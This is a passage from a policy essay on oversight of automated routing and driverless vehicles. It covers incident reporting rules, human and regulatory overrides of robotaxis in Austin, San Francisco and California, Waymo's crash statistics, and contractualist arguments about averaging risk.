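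Road routing appears to have nothing comparable. Drivers can report map errors to Google Maps or Waze, but the report goes to the company that runs the map, which doesn't have to publish it or say how it responded. Residents in the Wingate ambulance case said they had tried repeatedly to get the map corrected. CIRAS accepts reports from London's bus workers, so a driver there could report a timetable that leaves too little time at stops. But that covers one group of workers, and the scheme wasn't designed to investigate software.

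A scheme for reporting routing errors could start with ambulance crews, dispatchers and bus drivers, who use these systems every day and often notice when a suggestion makes no sense. A dispatcher who rejects the computer's choice and sends a closer ambulance may have prevented a death, but the official record will show only a normal response. The dispatcher may also prefer not to mention it if managers discourage people from overriding the system. Confidentiality would make reporting easier, but nobody would report a bad choice that looked normal to everyone. The number of reports also wouldn't show how common the problem is, because some people report far more readily than others.

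### What US companies have to report

The United States has a compulsory reporting system for automated vehicles. AAMVA, the association of American motor vehicle administrators, calls it the only such mechanism now operating. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) created it in 2021 and set out the current rules in its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025). They apply to named companies that make or operate self-driving cars, and to makers of "Level 2" systems, which steer and control speed while a human driver supervises.

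A company has to report a crash if its system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact and the crash was serious enough. It has five days to report if someone died or went to hospital, if an airbag went off, or if a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other person outside a car. For self-driving cars, the five-day rule also covers crashes in which a vehicle had to be towed. Less serious crashes of self-driving cars go into monthly reports. Companies that don't comply risk civil penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

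The order defines a crash as a physical impact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. The table applies the rules to some examples.

| Event | Does the company have to report it? |
|---|---|
| A robotaxi knocks over and bruises a pedestrian | Yes, within five days |
| A robotaxi scrapes a parked car, causing $500 of damage | Yes, in a monthly report |
| Another car bumps a stationary robotaxi, causing $500 of damage and no injuries | No |
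| A car using a Level 2 system scrapes a wall, with no airbag or injury | No |
| A robotaxi brakes hard and stops just short of a child | No |
| A driver in an ordinary car follows a phone app into a river and dies | No |

Near misses therefore fall outside the rules, as do delays, even when a robotaxi blocks an ambulance. Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) reports that NHTSA warned developers about this problem in July 2026. Under the order, NHTSA may consider incidents without a crash and open an investigation, but someone else has to tell the agency about them.

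#### Why NHTSA left near misses out

Some people who commented on NHTSA's crash-reporting rules in 2026 wanted them to cover more. NHTSA replied in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) that reports of near misses, or of automated systems successfully preventing a crash, would add to the burden on companies, which it had just reduced. Before 2025, companies had to report every crash of a self-driving car, however minor. NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) estimated that the narrower rules would take the industry 19,208 hours a year, down from 31,319, at about two hours per report.

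This objection has some force. NHTSA expects about 5,425 reportable crashes of self-driving cars a year. If companies also had to report ten near misses for each crash, at two hours apiece, those reports would take another 108,500 hours, more than five times the current total. But the two hours include time for an engineer, managers and a lawyer to consider a single event. A self-driving car already records its speed and surroundings, so a company could count hard stops automatically and send in a monthly total.

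A total would be hard to interpret without the distance driven, and NHTSA has also declined to collect companies' mileage under the order. It says the order is meant to give early warning of defects, not to compare companies. A cautious car may also brake more often because it is avoiding danger, so a company that had to publish its hard stops might be tempted to make its cars brake later. Time-to-collision would help distinguish cautious braking from a narrow escape.

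The rules can also miss crashes because a company has to report a crash only after it has received "notice" of it. Consumer Reports (2026), citing federal investigators, described two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise, a Level 2 system. Ford learned of one from a social media post two weeks later, and of the other when investigators contacted it after a month. Ford was collecting data from its cars to evaluate the system, but hadn't designed the data collection to send the company information about crashes.

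Consumer Reports wanted to require companies that have the technology to monitor their vehicles to find and report such incidents. NHTSA kept its definition of notice and pointed out that notice can come from any source, including the press and customers. A company therefore isn't allowed to ignore a newspaper story about an incident, but it doesn't have to look for incidents itself. This gap would matter more for near misses, which rarely reach the press.

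Even a full report may reveal little about routing. NHTSA declined to require data on congestion or traffic signal timing, and said companies could mention such details in their written account of the crash. But a company can ask NHTSA to keep parts of that account confidential. A reader of the public version might learn that a robotaxi hit a barrier without learning why the software had sent it down that road.

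NHTSA plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, which will give people another chance to argue for near-miss reports. It also plans a separate rule for assessing self-driving cars. According to a summary published by OMB, the White House budget office, NHTSA will identify measures to "predict and to track safety outcomes", which could include surrogate measures such as hard braking. The plan concerns self-driving vehicles, so it wouldn't require anything of a company whose app sends human drivers towards a missing bridge.

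## Field reports: who can override the system, and how fast

Crash reports and hospital statistics arrive long after the event. The people who can still prevent the harm are usually a police officer at a junction, a dispatcher at a screen or a driver on a dark road. Whether they can override an automated decision depends on four conditions:

- Someone notices that the decision is wrong or dangerous.
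- That person has the authority to change it, or can reach someone who does.
- They have a control that works, such as a switch, a steering wheel or a phone line to the company.
- Enough time remains for the change to matter.

An override fails if any one of these is missing. The time condition is a sum:

time to notice + time to reach someone with authority + time to use the control < time until the harm

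A villager who knows that the bridge is gone may have all night to act, but has no authority over the map and can only report the error through a form. A driver who sees the gap in the headlights can brake, but may have only two seconds to do so. An official overseer can lack both time and a working control and still be blamed afterwards.

### Switching off the signals in Gurugram

Gurugram, a city near Delhi, is fitting 111 junctions with adaptive signals at a cost of 125 million rupees. Cameras measure the traffic on each approach, and software adjusts the length of the green light to match. Police often switch off the automatic timers and direct traffic themselves, according to Hindustan Times' *Gurugram smart signals struggle in rush hours, cops switch to manual mode* (September 2026).

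Officers said the system copes with steady afternoon traffic but not with rush hour, when drivers change lanes suddenly, motorcycles squeeze through gaps and queues spill back from one junction to the next. They also take over when a road floods or traffic has to use another route. An official on the project said the cameras detect vehicles within 20 to 30 metres, enough for about five cars in a lane. If the software has no other information, it gets much the same reading from a ten-car queue as from one a kilometre long. It would then keep using unsuitable timings without reporting a fault.

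An officer who stands at the junction and can reach the switch meets all four conditions. But this protection depends on where the police are. At one junction near Sector 70, the newspaper found that the light often didn't work and no officer was there.

The decision to take over is also informal. Satyapal Yadav, an assistant commissioner of traffic police, said "there are no specific protocols we follow". Without protocols, two officers at neighbouring junctions can make opposite choices, and nobody has to write down why. Experienced officers may not need a rule to recognise some problems, such as a flooded road.

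The city's development authority said it had no recorded cases of prolonged breakdowns. It couldn't give an average repair time because it doesn't keep separate records of minor breakdowns or maintenance calls. The project official said teams repair cameras within four hours, but nobody outside the authority can check that figure.

The same official, Manoj Saini, said the aim was "zero manual intervention on the roads". The city could reach zero by improving the software until officers no longer need to step in, or by taking away the switch, as London's ambulance managers did with their staff's override in 1992. The number alone wouldn't show which had happened. If Gurugram's officers noted the time, place and reason whenever they switched off a signal, the authority would have a list of where its software fails.

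### The blocked ambulance in Austin

Police in Gurugram can at least use the override switch themselves, whereas an officer who finds a driverless car in the way usually has to deal with the company that runs it.

At about 2 a.m. on 1 March 2026, a gunman opened fire at a bar on West Sixth Street in Austin, Texas. Three people died, including the gunman, and 14 others were injured. A Waymo robotaxi on its way to pick up a passenger stopped across a nearby street, in front of an ambulance. CBS News' *Viral Austin video renews concerns over self‑driving cars in emergencies* describes a bystander's video in which the car inches forward without clearing the way. An officer then appears to talk to the company through the car's external speaker before getting in and driving it away.

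FOX 7 Austin's *Austin 6th Street shooting* reported that the officer needed about two minutes. An ambulance service spokesperson said the officer had "followed established protocol", according to The Daily Dot's *Next level dystopian*. Austin therefore had the procedure that Gurugram lacks, but the officer still needed two minutes. Five council members objected in a letter to Waymo that the response had pulled emergency staff away from an active shooting to move a car.

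Waymo told FOX 7 Austin that the car "identified a road blockage and began executing a U-turn", which may well be true. A U-turn is a sensible response to a blocked road, but it can also put a car across the path of an ambulance.

Robert Luckritz, the head of the ambulance service, said the day after the shooting that "we don't believe it had any impact on patient outcomes", because crews had reached the scene within 57 seconds. Other paramedics were already treating the wounded, which makes serious harm less likely. But 57 seconds was when the first crew arrived, not when the ambulance behind the car did. Luckritz was also judging early, and the marathon study showed that a two-minute delay is very hard to detect in the records of a few patients.

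#### Half an hour to draw a boundary

The car probably should not have been there. When Austin's dispatchers expect many emergency vehicles at a scene, they email the robotaxi companies and ask them to set up a geofence, a zone on a digital map that the cars have to avoid. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin first responders raise concerns about self-driving vehicles*, dispatchers usually ask for a radius of 1,000 feet (about 300 metres) for at least an hour.

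Paige Ellis, who chairs the council's mobility committee, said the companies put the zone into effect about half an hour after the dispatchers' request. If she is right, this delay was far longer than the two minutes reported in the news. Dispatchers had noticed the danger within minutes, but they couldn't control the cars directly. Someone at each company apparently had to receive the email and act on it, and Ellis didn't say which step took the time.

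Waymo says it has since adopted geofencing requirements for major events that match or exceed what the city asked for. It didn't attend the council's April hearing, but said it had met more than 15 city officials. According to Texas Public Radio's *Austin first responders highlight concerns with self-driving vehicles during emergencies* (2026), Waymo also gave city and state officials a detailed, confidential account of the incident. Officials can learn from it, but residents can't use it to check whether the company has fixed the cause of the delay.

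First responders also told the hearing that driverless cars had entered flooded roads and ignored officers who were directing traffic by hand. Matt Holmes, a fire battalion chief, said his department had offered to stage practice scenes for Waymo with hose lines and hand signals, but the company had yet to accept. Hand signals are a form of override, and if a car doesn't recognise them, the officer has to find another way to control it.

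Austin couldn't order any of the companies to change, because Texas law leaves the regulation of driverless vehicles to the state. The council asked that the state's motor vehicle department be able to restrict a fleet immediately after a serious crash. In June the state announced rules that will require licences and emergency response plans (EMS1, *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents*, 2026). The same month, body-camera footage from Dallas showed a deputy constable driving away an empty Waymo that was blocking crews after a fatal gas explosion (DeLatte, *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion*, 2026).

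### When many cars need help at once

Driverless cars sometimes ask remote staff for help, which works as long as only a few ask at once. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that large numbers of Waymo's cars froze in December 2025 when a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco. The cars had been asking remote staff for confirmation at intersections.

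An example with invented numbers shows how quickly a queue can build. Suppose 20 remote operators each need 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. On a normal evening, 10 requests come in each minute and nobody waits long. If the traffic lights go out and requests rise to 100 a minute, the queue grows by 60 a minute. After five minutes, 300 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait another seven and a half minutes. The operators are working as fast as before, but cars are now stopped at dozens of junctions without working lights.

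The company's average response time over the year would barely change. A company that plans its staffing around typical demand assumes that its cars will need help at different times, but a power cut makes them all need it at once. The safety case for the Welsh railway had a similar weakness, because it treated two failures as independent and one fault then caused both.

San Francisco officials told CNN, whose investigation Maxwell summarises, that the city often has to send police officers to stalled robotaxis. An officer then provides the override that Waymo's staff couldn't. Waymo replied that the incidents make up a tiny fraction of its millions of rides, and that it had more than halved the emergency calls it makes about passengers. Those calls are a different problem from stalled cars, and a fraction of all rides is a poor measure of a failure that affects many cars in one hour.

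### The federal regulator's letter

By July 2026 these cases had led the US road-safety regulator to write to the whole industry. NHTSA (2026) described a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other first responders. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and failed to respond to flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones.

Jonathan Morrison, who heads the agency, wrote that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases'" and that a failure to handle them is a "functional insufficiency". In engineering, that term usually means a limit of the design rather than a broken part. It also fits most silent failures, because a car that stops in front of an ambulance while working as designed has no fault to report.

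Morrison told developers to make the problem a priority and said NHTSA would arrange meetings with them by the end of the month. He threatened enforcement in general terms, but The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* pointed out that the letter set no penalties. NHTSA also gave no count of incidents, so the letter is good evidence that the problem recurs but doesn't show how often. Leong (2026) reports in *NHTSA Slams Self-Driving Cars For Blocking Fire Trucks And Ambulances* that first-responder leaders had told regulators the performance of driverless fleets, Waymo's in particular, was "backsliding". More cars on the road could create the same impression even if each car were improving, and the number of incidents per mile would help distinguish the two explanations.

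In September, San Diego's council called for more safeguards around robotaxis (Trevellyan, 2026, *San Diego City Council calls for more safeguards surrounding robotaxis*). But a federal letter or a council vote doesn't give an officer at a blocked junction any new control over the car. California has tried to give officers that control by law.

### California's deadlines

Section 38751 of California's Vehicle Code, which came into force on 1 July 2026, applies to vehicles that operate with no human operator on board. Counsel Stack's *California § 38751* (2024) reproduces the text. Dispatchers, police officers and other first responders can use the powers in the table.

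| What the official does | What the company must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Phones the company's emergency line | Have a remote operator pick up | 30 seconds |
| Uses the voice link in the car | Connect the official to a remote operator | 30 seconds |
| Sends a geofencing message | Direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area | Two minutes |

The remote operator must be able to immobilise the car, let the official move it, or make it move as the official directs. Some cars also have a manual override on board, and the company has to give police and firefighters access to it and train them to use it. The section doesn't mention ambulance crews at that point, although they are often the people waiting behind the car. The permit rules in California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* require companies to certify that they meet these duties. (The DMV is the state's Department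 of Motor Vehicles.)

The rules therefore give a known group of people both authority and a means of control, and they limit how long the company can take to respond. None of the deadlines covers the time until the road is clear. An officer might spend 20 seconds reaching the car, 30 waiting for an answer, 40 explaining the problem and 30 driving the car away. The company would have complied in full, even though the process took two minutes, the same as in Austin.

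The two-minute geofencing deadline has a similar gap. A car travelling at 40 km/h covers about 1.3 kilometres in that time, so one that is a kilometre away when the dispatcher sends the message could reach the scene before the company has to act. Crossing the 300-metre radius that Austin uses would take it less than half a minute. Two minutes would still be a great improvement on half an hour.

A stricter earlier draft, California DMV's *Article 3.7 Express Terms* (2025), defined an avoidance area as a place where "operation of autonomous vehicles is prohibited" until the public agency allowed travel to resume. Commenters objected that this went further than the statute, which only requires a company to issue a direction to its fleet. The department agreed to follow the statute's wording, as it explains in its *Final Statement of Reasons*.

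If a car enters the area anyway, the company can answer under the final text that it sent the direction on time, whereas the draft would have made the car's presence a violation. The department's announcement, California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), still describes something close to the draft. It says that driverless cars "are not permitted to enter" and that a company whose cars do so may face restrictions or suspension. The department may be able to impose these under its general safety powers, but a company could reasonably dispute that.

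The 30-second rules also cover only calls from officials. They don't limit how long a car that requests help may wait for an answer, which was the problem in San Francisco's power cut. If the same operators handle both kinds of request, a company could meet the legal deadline by answering the police first while its stalled cars wait longer.

California collects more information than the federal government. Companies must report hard braking, immobilised vehicles and miles travelled, so the state will have the mileage and some of the near-miss data that NHTSA declined to require. Regulators could compare immobilisations per mile between companies, or between an ordinary week and a week with a power cut.

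### Taking a fleet off the freeway

A regulator can also override a whole fleet by changing its permit. California's DMV did this to Waymo in November 2026 after two incidents near San Francisco. On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down.

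The officer had noticed the problem and had full legal authority to stop the car, but the only way to do so quickly enough was to use the patrol vehicle. A phone line that takes 30 seconds is little help here, because a car travelling at 100 km/h covers more than 800 metres in that time.

On 11 November the California DMV barred Waymo from driverless operation on all the state's freeways. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reported that the department found the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones where people were working. Waymo had already paused freeway service over the same problem in May and recalled its cars in June. It returned to the freeways in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026), but any changes it had made did not solve the problem.

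The new permit rules allow this kind of restriction to take effect at once. A company has five days to request a hearing, and the department must hold it within 21 days of the request, but the restriction stays in force meanwhile. Waymo must show that it has corrected the problem before its cars can return. Austin's council, by contrast, could only invite Waymo to a meeting.

Waymo replied that the encounters on Route 101 "did not involve any injuries or collisions". It called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" and pointed to its crash record, but suspended freeway rides in its other markets while it reviewed its performance. It continued testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

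No one was injured, but that doesn't resolve the department's concern. A car that enters a work zone without hitting anyone is a near miss, and NHTSA's reporting order covers only crashes, so Waymo's crash figures don't show how often this happens. The department could act before anyone got hurt because it treated the incursions themselves as evidence.

WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026) quotes Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, who welcomed the order as "more of a firm hand than we've seen before". The order was quick for a regulator but far too slow to be an emergency control. It came six days after the first of the two incidents and more than five months after the pause in May. Such an order protects future road crews, but a crew already working in a closed lane still needs barriers and a car that recognises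 them.

### What a town can do about an app

A navigation app poses a different problem for a town, because drivers can ignore the route but mostly follow it. The town has no permit to restrict and no operator to call, so it can only change the road.

In January 2018, Leonia, New Jersey, a town near the George Washington Bridge into New York, closed about 60 streets to non-residents during rush hours. It used signs and fines to keep out commuters whose apps were sending them through the town. A judge struck down the ban later that year because Leonia lacked the authority to impose it without the state's approval.

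*You Can Get There From Here*, in Communications of the ACM, describes Hall Lane, a narrow country road in Newtown, Connecticut, that usually carries 125 to 150 vehicles a day. Whenever an accident blocked the nearby interstate, apps sent about 600 drivers down the lane, some in buses or in lorries with 50-foot trailers. At least three heavy vehicles got stuck and had to be towed, which blocked the lane for everyone else.

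After studying the traffic for about a year, the town made Hall Lane one-way. The police chief, David Kullgren, says this has helped and that neighbouring streets haven't suffered so far. But the restriction applies all day to everyone, including residents, while the problem lasted a few hours at a time. The town had no way to close the lane to diverted traffic only while the interstate was blocked.

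The city of Berkeley, California, put giant flowerpots in intersections. They slow traffic, the apps record the lower speeds, and the routing software becomes less likely to send drivers down those streets. This changes routes indirectly, without the company's cooperation, but the flowerpots could also slow an ambulance.

Newtown's representative in the state legislature, Mitch Bolinsky, wanted to regulate the apps directly. His bill, HB 5071, would stop their operators from proposing routes that "detour heavy motor vehicle traffic from commuter routes onto local roads". The phrase could mean lorries or a lot of cars. If it means lorries, an app would need data on what its user is driving, which ordinary phone apps often lack. When the magazine reported on the bill, it was still in committee and might not advance, so the one-way sign remained the measure that had changed traffic on Hall Lane.

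Jane Macfarlane, who directs a transport research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, doubts that such a ban would be easy to implement, because routers have to produce answers while people are driving and can't take much else into account. That objection is weaker for a fixed list of roads because, as the bridge example showed, a router can delete a link or penalise it heavily with very little extra computation. Deciding which trips belong on a street is harder, since a delivery driver and a commuter avoiding a jam may take the same turn.

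Connecticut already has plans that could serve as the list. A regional council and state agencies drew them up in 2011 to keep diverted traffic on state roads when an accident closes the interstate. Kullgren and Bolinsky want the app companies to use them. Bolinsky suggests making the state transport department the single point of contact, because 169 towns sending in their own preferences would be an unreasonable burden. This would let a named official change routes within minutes, if the companies agreed to act on the messages. Google, which owns both Waze and Google Maps, didn't respond to the magazine's questions.

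### Human overrides can also cause harm

People make mistakes when they override software, and they take time to do it. An officer at one junction can't see the next, and may hold a light green until cars fill it. A dispatcher may distrust a correct proposal. A mistaken geofencing order could clear taxis from the streets around a hospital while patients wait for them, much as the false closures on Google Maps sent Scottish traffic onto a single-track road.

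Little direct evidence shows how often this happens. The half-hour delay in Austin suggests that an override can be slow when it must pass through several people and an inbox, but Ellis's account doesn't establish that human error caused the delay. London in 1992 is a clearer case. Control-room staff there probably made things worse by clearing the computer's exception messages, although the system was already failing.

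California's rules for driverless lorries also guard against human error. When a remote assistant has to choose another route, the company can't let them rely only on a consumer map program that ignores the limits for that kind of lorry. Otherwise the assistant could override a safe automated route and send the lorry under a bridge that is too low.

Gurugram looks like a good place to measure whether officers direct traffic better than software. To make the comparison fair, the city would have to choose at random, in advance, which evenings the police may override the signals at a junction, with an exception for floods and ambulances. Otherwise, hours under manual control would have longer queues even if every officer improved the flow, because officers take over when traffic is at its worst.

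Checking also delays ambulances when the computer is right. Suppose a dispatcher spends 20 seconds reviewing each of 100 proposals before sending an ambulance. The reviews take 2,000 seconds. If five proposals are wrong and each correction saves four minutes, the corrections save 1,200 seconds, so the average patient waits 8 seconds longer than without checks. Whether the checks are worthwhile depends on whether delaying twenty patients by 20 seconds each does more harm than delaying one by four minutes.

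Dispatchers could avoid most of that delay by sending the computer's chosen ambulance at once and reviewing the choice while it travels. If the choice was wrong, they could send a closer ambulance. The 95 patients with a correct proposal would lose no time, and the other five would still get most of the benefit of the review. This works for an ambulance because the crew can turn round, but not for a car that has already driven into a closed lane. In that case, the software has to recognise the danger itself or a physical barrier has to stop the car.

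## When good average results are taken as proof of acceptability

In an invented example, a city installs new signal timings on a main road that carries 40,000 vehicles a day. The timings save each vehicle 6 seconds, or 4,000 minutes a day. They also delay each of the road's 12 daily ambulance runs by 90 seconds, or 18 minutes a day. Those delays reduce the total saving by less than half a percent, to 3,982 minutes, so the city reports a success in its evaluation.

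Including the ambulances lowers the average saving only from 6 seconds per trip to 5.97. To find bad trips, traffic engineers often look at the 95th percentile, the delay that only the worst 5% of trips exceed. But the 12 ambulance runs make up just 0.03% of the 40,012 trips, so even the 99.9th percentile could stay the same.

Reporting the longest added delay on any trip would reveal the 90-second delay, unless a broken-down car held someone up for longer. A separate average for ambulances is more reliable. The city could also set a limit in advance, such as no more than 10 seconds of added delay on any emergency run. All 12 runs would exceed that limit, no matter how much time other drivers saved.

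These figures help only if somebody thinks of ambulances in advance. Gilbert (2021) similarly argues in *Modes of Deliberation in Machine Ethics* that operators of driverless fleets should monitor and optimise for measures of a fleet's wider effects before anyone calls its routing good.

The harm from the timings can be roughly estimated. In the marathon study, about 3.3 more patients in every 100 died when ambulances took 4.4 minutes longer. If harm is proportional to delay, a 90-second delay would cause about 1.1 more deaths per 100 such patients. If one in 100 of the 4,380 runs a year carries such a patient, the timings would cause about one death every two years. The true number could be much lower or higher, because the study's patients were mostly elderly and harm may not be proportional to delay. Any such deaths would probably be untraced harms.

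### The case for averages

An average includes everyone, even people who will never know that a system helped them. A driver who avoids a crash because the other car braked in time has nothing to report to a newspaper. A city that judged systems only by their visible failures would ignore these people.

This matters most when the alternative is also dangerous. According to The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*, 36,640 people died on US roads last year. If driverless cars 10% safer than human drivers had done all that driving, about 3,700 more people would be alive, but almost 33,000 would have died in crashes involving driverless cars. News coverage of those deaths could easily persuade the public to ban the safer system.

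In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, the head of the association of US state highway safety offices complains that people have expected automated vehicles to be flawless while quietly accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. Waymo cites a study by the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, which found that allowing automated cars onto the road when they were only slightly safer than people prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

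The argument also applies to lists of failures. CNN's investigation, which Maxwell summarises, found records of hundreds of incidents in which Waymo's cars allegedly entered construction zones, failed to yield to pedestrians or drove into flooded streets. A human driver would probably have avoided many of these mistakes. But the list can't show whether these mistakes are more common than those that only humans make, such as driving drunk, because that comparison requires a rate for each.

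### Waymo's crash record

Waymo publishes such rates and updates them every few months. The latest update covers 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver up to June 2026 in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
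| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |

Injury crashes were also less frequent for pedestrians (93% lower), cyclists (86%) and motorcyclists (82%).

Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports it must file with NHTSA. It calculates the human rates from police records and traffic counts in the counties where it operates, giving more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because busy streets have more crashes per mile than quiet ones. Waymo also raises the human injury rate to account for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that adjustment, Waymo's injury rate would still be roughly three-quarters lower than the human rate.

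The raw data are public. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* points out that journalists at the newsletter Understanding AI regularly check how Waymo classifies its crashes and have occasionally found errors.

#### An independent check

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, tested the claim differently. In the preprint *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read reports of 977 incidents involving self-driving cars from 2021 to 2024. To remove scrapes that human drivers rarely report, they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each incident to the police if the car had been an ordinary one. This left 64 crashes of driverless Waymo cars in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, which is 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas.

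The researchers had to make subjective judgements from short, partly censored descriptions, and they relied on Waymo's mileage figures because no US rule requires companies to publish their mileage. But three researchers coded the reports and counted doubtful cases against Waymo. Their figure for the reduction in injury crashes, 81%, is very close to Waymo's.

Smaller groups are harder to judge. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 3% higher than that of human drivers, based on two crashes. Its rate of crashes involving cyclists was 19% higher, based on three, and the true rate could plausibly have been anything from about 60% lower to more than three times as high. Waymo's later figures, from over five times as many miles, make a higher risk to cyclists look unlikely, but in 2024 nobody could have ruled it out from the overall average.

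Deaths are rarer still. At the human rate in the IIHS data, there would be about one fatal crash in 50 million miles, so the absence of any in Waymo's study could easily be luck. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to publish a separate comparison for deaths. The safety researcher Philip Koopman told The New Republic that it would take a billion miles.

Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that some critics say the comparison mainly shows that new cars with automatic braking are safer than old ones. Waymo responds with a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, in which injury claims were 92% lower than for all human-driven cars and 90% lower than for recent models. Waymo worked on the study with the insurer Swiss Re, so it isn't independent, but if it is right, the age of the cars explains little of the difference.

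About half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS crashes had nobody inside. An empty car has no passenger to injure, which lowers the injury rate even if the software drives no better. Fewer injuries benefit the public, but that benefit could disappear if empty cars add a lot of traffic. The empty cars also can't explain why airbags deployed 82% less often.

#### What the comparison leaves out

Waymo's comparison excludes freeways, where the company says it has driven too few miles. It also excludes Waymos parked in valid spaces and crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo. Police records treat human-driven cars the same way, so these last two exclusions make the comparison fairer, but they can hide a car's influence on other people's crashes. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes an SUV that tried to drive around a Waymo on a freeway and hit a pickup truck, which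 broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet.

Events without a crash, such as the blocked ambulance in Austin, don't appear. In a recall report published by NHTSA (2026), Waymo says seven of its cars drove between cones into freeway construction lanes on 18 May 2026. It attributes this to the cars failing to recognise the construction zone, "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", or both. The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* lists earlier recalls over telephone poles, gates and illegal behaviour around school buses.

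None of this gives much reason to doubt that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers on the streets it compared, but it does limit what can be concluded from that result. Waymo says the comparison isn't meant to establish whether its cars are "safe enough", which it decides through a separate review before each release. Teoh and colleagues also write that a lower crash rate than humans doesn't make a fleet "safe", because the human figures include drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers.

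Waymo's publicity is less careful. Waymo (2026) announced that at least 841 people had avoided injury, but according to a footnote, this is the estimated number of injury crashes prevented, assuming at least one injured person in each. Nobody can name these people, just as nobody could name the patients who died because of the marathons. Still, anyone who accepts statistical evidence of those deaths should also accept statistical evidence of prevented injuries.

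### Who gains and who bears the risk

In the signal example, the change that saves drivers 6 seconds delays patients by 90. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) calls this problem risk transfer and lists it, along with negligence and equity, among the reasons why a lower net risk than human drivers isn't enough. A company that skips a basic safety check is negligent even if its cars have a good record overall.

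Many of the people who need an ambulance may not drive the road, which would weaken a defence of the timings on the ground that drivers and patients are the same people at different times. Suppose the ambulances serve an area of 60,000 people, and 20,000 of them drive the road twice a day, each saving 73 minutes a year. One death every two years, spread evenly over all the residents, gives each a yearly risk of about 1 in 120,000. Some drivers might accept that risk for the time they save. But the other 40,000 residents bear the risk and save no time, and they probably include most of the people too old or ill to drive, who are the most likely to need an ambulance.

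These residents didn't agree to the change either. In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, Schneier quotes a commenter who compares driverless cars with drug trials. The commenter argues that a company whose cancer drug kills a patient can't avoid regulation by saying that people would have died of cancer anyway. The comparison is useful on consent, because people in drug trials sign up and pedestrians don't, though pedestrians never consented to human drivers either. It is weaker as an objection to averages, because regulators approve drugs largely on average results from trials. The comparison best supports independent monitoring, with the power to stop the trial early.

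Koopman wrote to a reader, "The comparison to humans is valid, but the net statistical approach is not." He expects people to compare robotaxis with human drivers one incident at a time because society will demand it, even if it isn't the best way to reduce total harm. He may well be right about how the public will react, but judging every incident separately can lead to more injuries, so the demand needs a moral argument behind it.

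### Justifying a risk to each person

The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon set out a theory called contractualism in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). It holds that an act is wrong if every principle that would allow it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. Each person objects on their own behalf, and nobody may add up small complaints from many people to outweigh one large one.

Scanlon's best-known example is Jones, a technician trapped under equipment at a television station and receiving painful electric shocks. Freeing him would interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon argues that the station must free him at once, however many people are watching, because no single viewer would lose anything comparable.

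In the signal example, the new timings would save each driver 6 seconds but delay a patient's ambulance by 90 seconds, which could kill her. Her complaint against adopting the timings is stronger than any one driver's complaint against rejecting them, however many drivers there are. The city must therefore reject the timings or find a way to protect the ambulances.

Critics object that the number of people harmed should sometimes matter. A strict reading would require the city to prevent one death rather than a thousand broken legs. Some philosophers, including Alex Voorhoeve, therefore add up complaints, but only those serious enough to compete with the largest one. A thousand broken legs might then outweigh a death, but no number of 6-second delays would.

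#### Before or after the outcome

Contractualists also disagree about when to compare complaints. On the ex post view, they compare what actually happens to each person, so someone who dies has a complaint based on the death, however unlikely it was. On the ex ante view, they compare everyone's prospects beforehand and reduce each complaint in line with the risk, so a 1 in 120,000 chance of death gives someone a much weaker complaint than certain death would.

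The usual objection to the ex post view is that it forbids too much. It would rule out air travel, which will eventually kill somebody on the ground, because no passenger's saved time can justify a death. It would also rule out driverless cars the first time one killed somebody a human driver would not have hit. Defenders can reply that a ban also imposes heavy burdens on individuals. This reply is strong for driverless cars, because a ban could leave somebody else to die in a crash that the software would have avoided. Both people then have equally strong complaints, and it seems fair to choose the option under which fewer people die.

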